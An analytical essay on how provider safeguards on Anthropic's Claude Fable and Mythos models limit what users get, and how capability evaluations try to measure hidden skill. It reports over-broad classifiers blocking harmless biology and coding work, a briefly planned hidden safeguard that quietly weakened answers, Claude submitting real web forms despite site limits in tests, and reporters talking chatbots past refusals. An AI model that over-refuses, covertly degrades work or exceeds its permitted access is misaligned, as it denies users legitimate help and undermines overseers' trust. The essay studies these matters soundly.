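Trained habits stay in a model's weights until someone retrains it. A provider can also restrict a model with rules and software outside the weights, which it can change quickly. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, with different safeguards. Comparing them is the best public case for measuring the policy gap, the performance that a provider's restrictions remove. If Mythos can do something that Fable can't, the skill is also in Fable's weights.

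### What a provider can adjust

Usage terms are the simplest restriction because they can forbid a use without blocking it. Anthropic's terms, for example, forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. Written rules do little against people willing to break them, so Anthropic also enforces this one with software. Terms can also impose conditions on every user. Anthropic required anyone using Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, which may have ruled out the model for firms with strict confidentiality duties.

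The ranking of instructions also gives app builders control, which is how the online shop could limit its assistant to orders and returns. This restriction applies only within the app, so the user can often avoid it by using the same model elsewhere.

Providers also choose which reasoning-effort settings to offer and which one is the default. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, concludes from Anthropic's figures that Fable 5 writes more accurate code when it has a larger thinking budget. A low default can therefore lower the performance users get without blocking anything. But the highest setting isn't always the best. On Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending business, Fable 5 did better at "high" effort than at "max".

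Rate limits and prices restrict how much work a user can ask for. For the first week after Fable 5 went back on sale in July 2026, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it. After that, they had to pay for what they used. The launch price was $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. An agent that read 5.5 million tokens over 100 steps would have cost $55 for reading alone, before any discount for repeated text.

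A provider can also withhold a model from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyberdefenders and companies that provide critical software. No prompt could have given anyone else access. Google has also limited the release of Gemini 4 Argon.

Safety classifiers are more selective than any of these because they act on individual requests. They account for most of the difference between Fable and Mythos.

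### Where a classifier draws the line

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a working attack that combines several software flaws. They also block ambiguous requests, such as one to find the flaws in a program, which both defenders and attackers want to do. Finally, they block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin.

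Because of the margin, the classifier may still catch a disguised harmful request, and a person who gets just past the classifier will usually reach only low-risk help. These safeguards are imperfect, and Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model completely resistant to misuse. It gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model had, knowing that this would block more harmless work.

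If harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier will flag more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will flag 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. The provider can raise the threshold for flagging a request to reduce false alarms, but the classifier will then usually miss more harmful requests. To reduce both kinds of error, the provider needs a better classifier.

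### What happened to a flagged request

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. Fable's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (copying a model's skills by training another model on its answers). A separate safeguard applied to work on frontier AI development.

The result of a flag depended on how the user reached the model:

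- In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, the request went automatically to the latest Opus model, which was then Claude Opus 4.8. The app told the user which model had answered.
- In the API, the request failed by default and the developer's software received a category of reason. Developers could write their own code to try another model, or turn on automatic fallback.
- Some other Anthropic interfaces always used the fallback, and users couldn't turn it off. The software recorded each switch as an event in the session.

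So the same question could get a weaker answer in Anthropic's app and no answer in another company's. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, adds that Claude Code recorded the switch from Fable to Opus in a log but not in the answer. A programmer who didn't check the log could easily blame Fable for Opus's work.

Anthropic estimated at launch that the classifiers triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions, and said that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. The rate for a particular user could be very different from this average. If security researchers accounted for 2 per cent of sessions and met a fallback in all of them, while everyone else did so in 3 per cent of theirs, the overall rate would still be only 4.9 per cent.

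The effect was greatest in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, but Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers flagged the tasks and Opus did them instead. When Anthropic turned the fallback off, so that the classifiers only blocked requests, Fable made no progress on the cybersecurity tests. Fable's own ability is the same as that of Mythos, and these results don't measure it.

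The cost of a classifier depends on how often it triggers and how much worse the replacement is. Let f be the share of tasks that it flags. If the full model would solve a share a of the flagged tasks and the fallback solves a share b, then

policy gap = f × (a − b).

On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Digital Applied reports that 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. That is a large f for a general test of computer skills. But Fable 5 scored only slightly below Mythos 5 on almost all the coding tests, so a − b was probably small, and Opus 4.8 could finish many of the flagged tasks.

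Fable 5.1, which followed in September, scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on a later version of this test. In a personal blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) notes that Anthropic's footnote attributes the difference to the cybersecurity safeguards, and complains that the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. If none of the difference was due to chance, f, the share of attempts the safeguards affected, must be at least 5.1 per cent, because a − b can't exceed 1. The true share was probably higher, because the fallback model would have solved some of the flagged tasks.

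### Five months of changes

The restrictions on Fable have changed repeatedly since its release:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on the general public |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, with almost all biology questions blocked |
| June 12 | US export controls | No access to Fable 5 until July 1 |
| July 1 | New cybersecurity classifier | More false alarms in routine coding |
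| August 7 | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that a US government directive forced the model offline in June, within three days of its release. The directive barred access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, however skilled they were at prompting.

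The US government had learned of a report that researchers had partly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the bypass was narrow and that other companies' public models could do the same things. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) confirms that access was restored on July 1 with a classifier meant to stop the reported technique. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

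Some customers thought the model had become worse, and the effect on them was much the same as if it had. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking firm found in a day that the weights were unchanged but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

By contrast, Anthropic loosened its restrictions on biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions at launch so that it could release the model for other work while it improved the classifier. It then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow, asked experts to comment on them, and used them to produce new training data. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks to another model by about 85 per cent. Fable could then help much more often with laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons. But questions about virology,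 toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, so Anthropic conceded that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

If the new classifier catches nearly as much dangerous work as the old one, as Anthropic says, then more than four in five of the biology fallbacks at launch were false alarms, which happened because the old classifier was too crude. Anthropic had expected many of them.

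Kelly reports the reduction in cybersecurity interventions in *Claude Fable 5.1*, a post on the software vendor Waxell's blog that cites Anthropic. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also began to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, but it widened the safety margin because the model was better at hacking. Anthropic said the classifiers would still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5.

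Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 has about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40 per cent fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. If these two subjects accounted for nearly all of Fable 5.1's blocks, about three-quarters must have concerned cybersecurity for the overall reduction to be 55 per cent. Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits and most biology research still trigger the classifiers. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests still go to the older Opus 4.8.

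If Fable 5.1 kept the August classifier and people kept asking similar questions, combining the biology figures (0.15 × 0.6) puts the current rate of biology fallbacks at roughly 9 per cent of the rate at launch. That is a large improvement for someone asking about a blood test, but it may have changed very little for a virologist, whose work Anthropic still means to block.

### Who can get fewer restrictions

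A professional whose work triggers the classifiers can apply for trusted access. Anthropic runs two such programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Its Life Sciences Verification Program offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. The programmes are separate because a biologist who needs help with a virus doesn't obviously need help with an exploit. Anthropic originally planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for biologists but keep the cybersecurity ones.

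Access for security teams has widened in stages. At first, only members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that protect critical software, could use Mythos 5. Other vetted teams could get reduced safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. In August, Anthropic announced an expansion of the programme and $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). In October, it set up three levels of access, including access to Mythos 5.1, so that teams could apply for the level that suited their work (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). According to the same announcement, the safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models "block most cyber work". Mythos 5.2, released in November, is also available through these programmes.

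OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking skills only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Both companies therefore judge the user as well as the request, which a classifier usually can't do.

Vetting gives the companies considerable power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that they now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Security firms have traditionally competed on staff, data and equipment. Now a firm with better access to models has an advantage that its rivals can't overcome by hiring good people. Established companies will also find it easier to prove their legitimacy than new companies or volunteers who maintain free software will.

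Anthropic offers a partial way round this with Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and tracks whether they get fixed. It runs on Mythos 5.2, and any Claude Enterprise customer can use it without joining the verification programme. Customers can use the model's skill for this one defensive job but can't direct the model freely.

Trusted access also means that the permitted methods, P, differ between users. An unvetted member of the public, a vetted biologist and a Glasswing partner each have a different ceiling with the same weights, so anyone reporting a single figure for the policy gap has to specify whose access it describes.

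### The limit that users couldn't see

Users were notified when Fable 5's classifiers for cybersecurity and biology triggered, but originally not when its safeguard for frontier AI development did. According to the first version of the system card, Fable would keep answering requests for help with this work, but less effectively, with no fallback and no notice.

Anthropic said it could impose the limit by altering the user's prompt before the model read it, using steering vectors, or applying a small amount of extra fine-tuning. Steering vectors are numbers added to a model's internal states to push its output in some direction. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

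Although these figures are small, the limit could have affected a large share of the requests from the organisations concerned. If those 0.1 per cent of organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, they would account for 0.1 per cent of all requests, and the limit would have affected nearly a third of theirs. They probably sent much more than average, which would make the share smaller.

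Anthropic's safeguard was meant to avoid speeding up other developers who might build dangerous systems without adequate protections. Anthropic currently describes it as covering work such as building pre-training pipelines, connecting many machines to train one model, and designing AI chips. It should not affect most AI research.

The reaction was angry. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* says the visible filters seemed oversensitive but accepts that Anthropic was entitled to use them. It calls the hidden limit the damaging part of Anthropic's safety policy. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called weakening answers without telling the user "shockingly hostile". In The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, a developer accuses the model of silently sabotaging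 its answers.

The main objection to silently weakening answers is that a user can't tell a weakened answer from a failed idea. Suppose a researcher has a promising way to make training more efficient and asks Fable to implement it. If Fable refuses, the researcher can write the code or use another model. If it quietly writes worse code, the experiment fails and the researcher may abandon a good idea. The researcher has no reason to appeal, because they don't know the code was weakened.

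*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard by changing a request until the warning disappears, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could release it sooner and with very few false alarms.

This is a real advantage, but false alarms do more damage when nobody can see them. Suppose a visible filter wrongly reroutes 50 requests in 10,000 and each mistake wastes five minutes, for a total of 250 minutes. If a hidden filter makes only one mistake in 10,000, but that mistake wastes an eight-hour working day, the total is 480 minutes, almost twice as much. Everyone who works on AI also has reason to suspect the hidden filter when they get an ordinary bad answer, since they can't confirm that their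 request was unaffected.

Anthropic reversed the policy on June 11, two days after the launch, and apologised for making the "wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and API users would receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction, though Willison would have preferred it to drop the whole category. Its explanation implies that the visible version may flag more harmless requests than the hidden one did. Judging by their earlier complaints, users accepted that fairly readily.

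A provider can tell users that a restriction has applied without explaining exactly how to avoid it. It should at least tell them which model answered, the general category of the flag, and how to apply for more access, so that legitimate users can try another option. A malicious user would also learn that the classifier had triggered, which makes probing easier, but a refusal or a sudden drop in quality would often reveal that anyway.

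The notice also has to appear where people will see it. A logged event is enough for a developer who knows to look for it, but it is little use to a manager who reads only the finished report and assumes that Fable wrote all of it.

### Do the restrictions justify their cost?

Safeguards against misuse also restrict legitimate users. Biologists developing drugs can't use the public version of the strongest Claude model for much of their work, and security teams lose help with everyday tasks. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of attacks on Fable 5.1 happened while the fallback model was running. If this holds in ordinary use, switching a user to the fallback model to prevent misuse may leave that user more exposed to attacks by others.

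Providers reply that they can't separate good uses from bad ones by subject. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. People who make live vaccines also have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. A person planning harm can describe the work as medical research, and a classifier receives only the description.

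The possible harms also differ greatly in size. In the invented example above, the classifier flagged 101 harmless requests for every harmful one. If each false alarm wastes ten minutes, stopping one harmful request wastes about 17 hours of other people's time. That would be far too much to prevent a minor nuisance, but well worth it if even a tiny fraction of the harmful requests would otherwise lead to an epidemic.

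This calculation assumes that the block prevents the harm. If an attacker can get equally good help from another model, the 17 hours gain only a short delay. Anthropic made a similar point in June, when it argued that weaker models could find every vulnerability in the report that alarmed the government. That was a good argument against taking Fable offline, and it is also an argument against blocking the same routine tasks within Fable, except as a buffer around more dangerous ones.

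Restrictions are better justified when a model is far ahead of the alternatives. Mythos 5 was much better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, and Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups cause chemical or biological harm. But open-weight models are catching up, as Bianco argues, so providers should keep reviewing what they block. The repeated changes to Fable suggest that Anthropic is doing this.

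The answer also depends on what the launch version is compared with. Biologists lost a great deal compared with an unrestricted Fable 5. But Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months. Compared with a delay, accountants and most programmers got a better model sooner, and biologists could use it for everything except biology. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios before any of the later changes that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline.

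On this evidence, broad limits at launch were defensible as a temporary measure, though the large reductions since then suggest that they were much broader than long-term safety required. The case for hiding a limit is far weaker. Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible one within days, so secrecy can't have been essential to releasing the model.

### Figures that would measure the loss

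Nobody outside the companies can calculate how much their policies reduce what users get. Anthropic publishes more than most, but its figures mainly describe relative changes, such as 55 per cent fewer blocks. That could mean blocks fell from 4 per cent of requests to 1.8 per cent, or from 0.4 per cent to 0.18 per cent.

The term "false positive" also needs a fixed meaning, because Anthropic has used it in two ways. The system card for Fable 5.1 applies it only to uses that the classifier isn't intended to block. This excludes harmless requests inside the safety margin, which Anthropic blocks on purpose, but Anthropic's August article on biology counts them as false positives. A provider could therefore report fewer false positives by switching to the narrower definition, while blocking just as much harmless work.

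Because Fable and Mythos share their weights, an independent auditor could measure the policy gap directly. The auditor would collect several hundred harmless tasks from each of a few professions, such as security analysts, biologists, AI engineers and accountants. Mythos, Fable and the fallback model would each attempt all of them with the same tools and budget. Graders who didn't know which model had done the work would score the results. This would give f, a and b for each profession. (Mythos retains some safeguards, so the true gap could be a little larger than the measured one.)

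A random sample of real flagged requests would show what share are harmless. Anthropic said that it would keep traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to identify false alarms, so it should be able to draw such a sample. About 1,070 requests would be enough to estimate that share to within 3 percentage points. Outside experts would have to judge the requests under strict privacy rules, and should report how many they couldn't classify. Providers should also publish the number of flags per thousand requests and how unevenly flags are spread across users, since an average per session shows neither.

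The useful figures on trusted access are how many applicants there were, what share were accepted and how long applicants waited, broken down by country and size of organisation. Auditors would also need to know how much harmful use the classifiers miss, although publishing the details could help attackers.

If Fable scored within a point or two of Mythos on the work of accountants and most programmers, those users could largely ignore provider policy and concentrate on their prompts, tools and budgets. If it scored 20 points lower on security analysts' work, and small firms waited weeks for a decision on their applications, the restrictions would seriously harm people they are supposed to protect. Providers could then reduce that harm by vetting applicants faster, without loosening the classifiers for the public.

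## Can capability evaluations allow for the gap?

Providers base restrictions like those on Fable partly on capability evaluations, tests of what a model can do. Testers who miss a latent skill may pass a dangerous model as safe. If they credit a model with skill it doesn't have, the provider may needlessly block useful work. Testers therefore try to estimate how far their results fall short of what other people could get from the model.

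### Choosing what to test

Testers who want to know what skills a model has should test it with as few restrictions as possible. Those who want to know what customers get should test the product, with its system prompt, classifiers and fallback. In the earlier notation, tests of the unrestricted model estimate C(W), or C(A) if the testers can also retrain it. Tests of the product estimate C(P) if the testers try hard, and something closer to u if they behave like ordinary customers.

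In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 to measure the underlying capability and Fable 5 to show what the public experiences, and labelled each result. The labels matter most in cybersecurity, where Fable's scores largely reflect the fallback model. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected charts in three sections, none of them about cybersecurity, that had said Mythos instead of Fable.

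Even the unrestricted model can exist in several versions. Anthropic used an early helpful-only version for expert attacks, trials with human participants and automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the finished Mythos 5 for automated tests related to new weapons, which rarely provoke refusals. It expected the two versions to have broadly similar dangerous skills but didn't compare them directly. The tests on the early version would have missed any dangerous skill added in the last stage of training.

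The choice of target also caused a dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) published the findings of a nonprofit that asked seven AI services common voter questions. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT.

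NPR covered the findings in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of their work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the NPR story. That comparison was internal, so outsiders can't easily judge it.

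Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because it had recently changed the default instructions on claude.ai to improve answers to people who ask how to vote, and a test through the API would miss that change. But in 2024, Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reported that companies had also blamed poor election answers in earlier tests on the use of APIs. Other companies build their own apps on these APIs, so voters may still get answers there without the protection of such instructions.

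NPR also tested five chatbots itself. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. NPR got around most of the refusals by saying the user was in a hurry, and after two or three prompts four of the chatbots gave lists of candidates to some of its invented voters. OpenAI objected that NPR designed the experiment to get a particular response and that it didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That may be true, but NPR was testing whether a rule holds when a user pushes a little, so typical use is the wrong comparison.

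### Sorting the failures

After choosing a target, testers have to decide what to do when the model fails. A failure may come from a missing skill or from a bug that anyone could fix in an afternoon. In guidelines from March 2024, METR divides failures into three kinds:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. For example, the scaffold may cut off the instructions, or the model may wrongly insist that it can't use the internet. An attentive person with no special knowledge could spot the problem and correct it.
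- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. The model might misunderstand a difficult technical idea or lose track of something it read earlier.
- **Trade-offs** have an easy fix for the task at hand, but the fix could cause trouble on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task. If it checks less, it may finish that task but make more mistakes elsewhere.

The procedure uses a development set of tasks, on which testers improve the agent, and a separate test set, on which they measure it:

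1. The testers train the model at least to follow instructions and use tools, put it in the best scaffold they have, and choose the version that performs best.
2. They run it on the development set and sort its failures.
3. They repair every spurious failure, try to reduce the others, and run the agent again. They can stop once they have dealt with all the major causes of failure, or with the five biggest if new ones keep appearing.
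4. They run the agent on the test set. They repair any spurious failures there too, but leave the real ones. They can either repair trade-offs at this stage or count whatever survived the earlier fixes as a failure.
5. They look for warning signs. A low score on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, and a much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that they have tuned the agent too closely to the first set.
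6. They describe why each unsuccessful run failed, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically.

METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model. If it works, the lock should make no difference to the final score.

When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It has kept the general plan. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, for about 1,000 runs. They also check for cheating and for runs that needed more tokens. The process usually takes at least a week or two.

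### From failures to a score

Suppose that an agent makes 100 runs on the test set. It succeeds in 40, and testers put the failures down to 15 spurious problems, 10 trade-offs and 35 real limitations. The score depends on what they do next:

| Treatment of the failures | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them all as failures | 40% |
| Repair and rerun the spurious ones | about 47% |
| Count the spurious ones as successes | 55% |
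| Count the spurious ones and the trade-offs as successes | 65% |

The second figure assumes that the 15 repaired runs succeed 47 per cent of the time, as the other 85 did. METR's guidelines allow testers either to rerun spurious failures or to count them as successes. Counting them as successes can overstate the model's ability, because a model that refused a task might also have failed at it. That may suit testers who worry more about missing a danger than exaggerating one.

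The 65 per cent figure is based on a different fix for each trade-off, although no single agent could be both careful and quick in the same situation. For someone who wants one agent for every task, 55 per cent is more realistic. But someone with a single important task can adjust the agent to suit it, so 65 per cent may be closer to what they could get.

If the runs are independent, chance makes the 40 per cent figure uncertain by about 10 points either way. The choice of rule for handling failures changes it by 25 points. A report that gives a score without stating that rule therefore leaves out the bigger source of uncertainty.

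How evaluators treat failures has noticeably changed at least one estimate. In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes on software tasks. METR then found that seven of its tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools that the agent didn't have. Leaving them out raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR had looked for faults only in failed runs, which biases the correction upwards, since a faulty task can also let a bad answer pass.

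### Other ways to look for missed skill

AISI wrote its elicitation protocol because methods varied between testers and often failed to carry over from one model or task to another. Under the protocol's checklist, researchers set a baseline, decide what kind of analysis to do and run a pilot study. They keep test answers out of the material they use to improve the agent, and they fix glaring failures before drawing conclusions. They also record techniques that didn't work, so that colleagues don't waste time on them.

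The baseline shows how much the elicitation effort has achieved. If a simple agent scores 40 per cent and months of work raise that to 42, more work of the same kind probably won't add much. The small gain could also mean that the team has been trying the wrong things. AISI admits that part of elicitation is a craft, and treats the more intuitive parts of prompt and scaffold design as norms that its staff keep revising.

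Testers can also report a curve of scores over token budgets, as AISI's budget studies do. METR draws one from a single set of runs by counting a run as a failure at every budget too small for it to finish. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the curve rose only modestly after 5 million tokens, although the agent could use 32 million. A flat curve is good evidence that a larger budget won't help that agent much, but a different scaffold might still make better use of the same tokens.

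Uplift trials compare people working with and without a model. Their results include the effects of users' mistakes, so they estimate u for the group tested, which has to resemble the people the testers are worried about. In one biology trial on Mythos 5, Anthropic used five teams of three, each with a PhD biologist, an operations expert and someone highly experienced with language models. Hong and colleagues' laboratory study tested novices, so its results can't show what such a team might do.

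### Why a safety margin is a guess

Even after thorough testing, somebody may soon find a better way to draw out a model's capabilities. A safety margin allows for such improvements. The developer acts when the measured capability plus the margin reaches a danger level.

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains a worked example. METR wanted an upper limit on what OpenAI's models might do over the next six months, assuming no break in the trend:

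1. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible values for the model's time horizon and for the growth rate of OpenAI's models.
2. It projected each combination forward. It started the growth 60 days early, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in-house before the release.
3. For each future date, it took a value higher than 97.5 per cent of the projections.

This gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured time horizon. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would give less than 20 hours. It judged that even this wouldn't be enough for a model to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive on its own outside human control.

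A simpler calculation shows how much the margin depends on the assumptions. April was about five months away, and adding the 60 days makes seven. METR's data fitted both a time horizon that doubles every seven months and one that doubles every four. Starting from 2 hours 42 minutes, the slower trend gives 5 hours 24 minutes and the faster one about 9 hours. But the measurement was uncertain, with a plausible range up to 5 hours 50 minutes, and from there the faster trend gives almost 20 hours. The data don't establish which of these margins is right.

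Events in 2026 suggest that such margins can easily be too small. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a METR employee who had forecast software skills on January 14 found the forecasts "much too conservative" a month later. On May 8, METR added an estimate for Claude Mythos Preview to its public list and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Mythos Preview is Anthropic's model, so this doesn't refute a projection about OpenAI. But anyone who had used 13 hours as a limit for the whole industry would probably have been wrong within weeks of the target date.

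A margin is of little use if testers can't measure the model's current capability. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered the top of the plausible range from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 soon solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. This made its upper limit difficult to estimate, because a model that solves the hardest available tasks might be slightly or vastly better than the test requires.

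A developer can avoid choosing a number by treating an uncertain case as dangerous. Anthropic couldn't say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 would significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it applied the protections meant for a model that would. This is cautious, but it also burdens legitimate users, as happened to biologists with Fable.

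### What Europe's code asks for

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to developers of the most advanced models. It is part of a voluntary 2025 code of practice that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Appendix 3.2, companies that sign must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation to reduce the risk of missing a skill or being deceived by the model. Their elicitation must at least match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, and the tools and scaffolds of its expected use.

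These requirements can call for different tests. Using its own scaffold, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. With Codex, it estimated less than an hour, though on a slightly different set of tasks. METR suspects that Codex suits a different way of working. Testing the model only in Codex would have missed most of what it could do alone, while results from METR's scaffold might be of little use to a Codex customer.

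Expected use also includes the language of the prompt, not only the scaffold. In Gardner's figures, 32 per cent of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English. Testers who worked only in English would have missed this. Testers sometimes have good reasons to depart from normal use. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed live web access from its internal evaluations after Claude submitted real forms on websites. Customers whose agents can browse the live web now use the model under conditions those evaluations don't reproduce.

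The code is more specific about resources. Testers should get the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists, and enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that lower the score. It lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR had about two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Eight days after first getting access, it learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing, and had to collect most of its results again.

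The code also mentions a safety margin for companies that want to skip some of the work because a new model is no riskier than an older one. The margin must be "sufficiently wide", but the code doesn't specify how wide or how to work that out.

Late in 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security* compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described at least some methods. The comparison lists Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as "Not Mentioned". Those five may have done work they didn't publish, and a company that hasn't signed the code has no duty under it. But outsiders have no reason to treat a low score from them as close to the most their models can do.

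The three companies that reported their methods allowed different numbers of attempts. Anthropic gave the model five attempts at long virology tasks, OpenAI allowed 12 at hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 at cybersecurity tasks. A model with an independent 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, 72 per cent in 12 and over 99 per cent in 50. Readers can't compare the scores unless they know the number of attempts. The institute also noted that OpenAI's system card didn't specify which evaluations used which techniques.

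The comparison covers models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Anthropic's June 2026 card does specify which model version its main groups of biology tests used, and in the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explains how it adjusted biology scores for refusals.

### When testers can stand in for everyone else

So far, every measured ceiling has been only a lower bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from an AI safety nonprofit, asks when testers can set an upper bound on what a particular group of people could do. Its argument goes roughly like this:

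1. The testers try to make the model do something dangerous, with at least as much access as the people they are worried about.
2. The testers are at least as capable as those people, in skill and in the amount of work they can put in.
3. The model, its safeguards and the available methods stay the same after the test.
4. Those people should therefore do no better than the testers did.

Testers don't have to find the most a model can do, as long as they get more out of it than the people they are standing in for. For example, 100 full-time contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a model, and each contractor is likely to be more skilled. If the contractors fail to misuse it, the terrorists will probably fail too.

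Step 2 is harder to satisfy when the group is large. Suppose an unusual prompt works, but each attempt has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it. Testers who make 1,000 attempts have about a 1 per cent chance of finding it, while at least one of a million users who try once each is almost certain to. The testers may miss it even if they are far better at prompting than any of those users.

Redwood Research accepts that no team can match the whole community working on open models. It argues that lone terrorists mostly depend on what that community publishes, which testers can read too. This argument holds if testers keep up with new methods and discoveries become public before a criminal uses them.

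The developer may also know techniques that outside testers don't. METR asked OpenAI to confirm that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI confirmed this, but METR couldn't verify it. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, though METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.

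Step 3 almost never holds for long. METR's 2024 guidelines give an example without intending to. Their list of real failures includes the difficulty of fitting everything an agent needs to remember on a long task into its limited context. Many scaffolds now handle this with compaction, which summarises earlier work. A tester who followed the guidelines in 2024 could have counted such a failure as a genuine limitation, although a change to the scaffold might have removed it. (Compaction might have helped those older models less, since newer ones also write better summaries and recover better from mistakes.)

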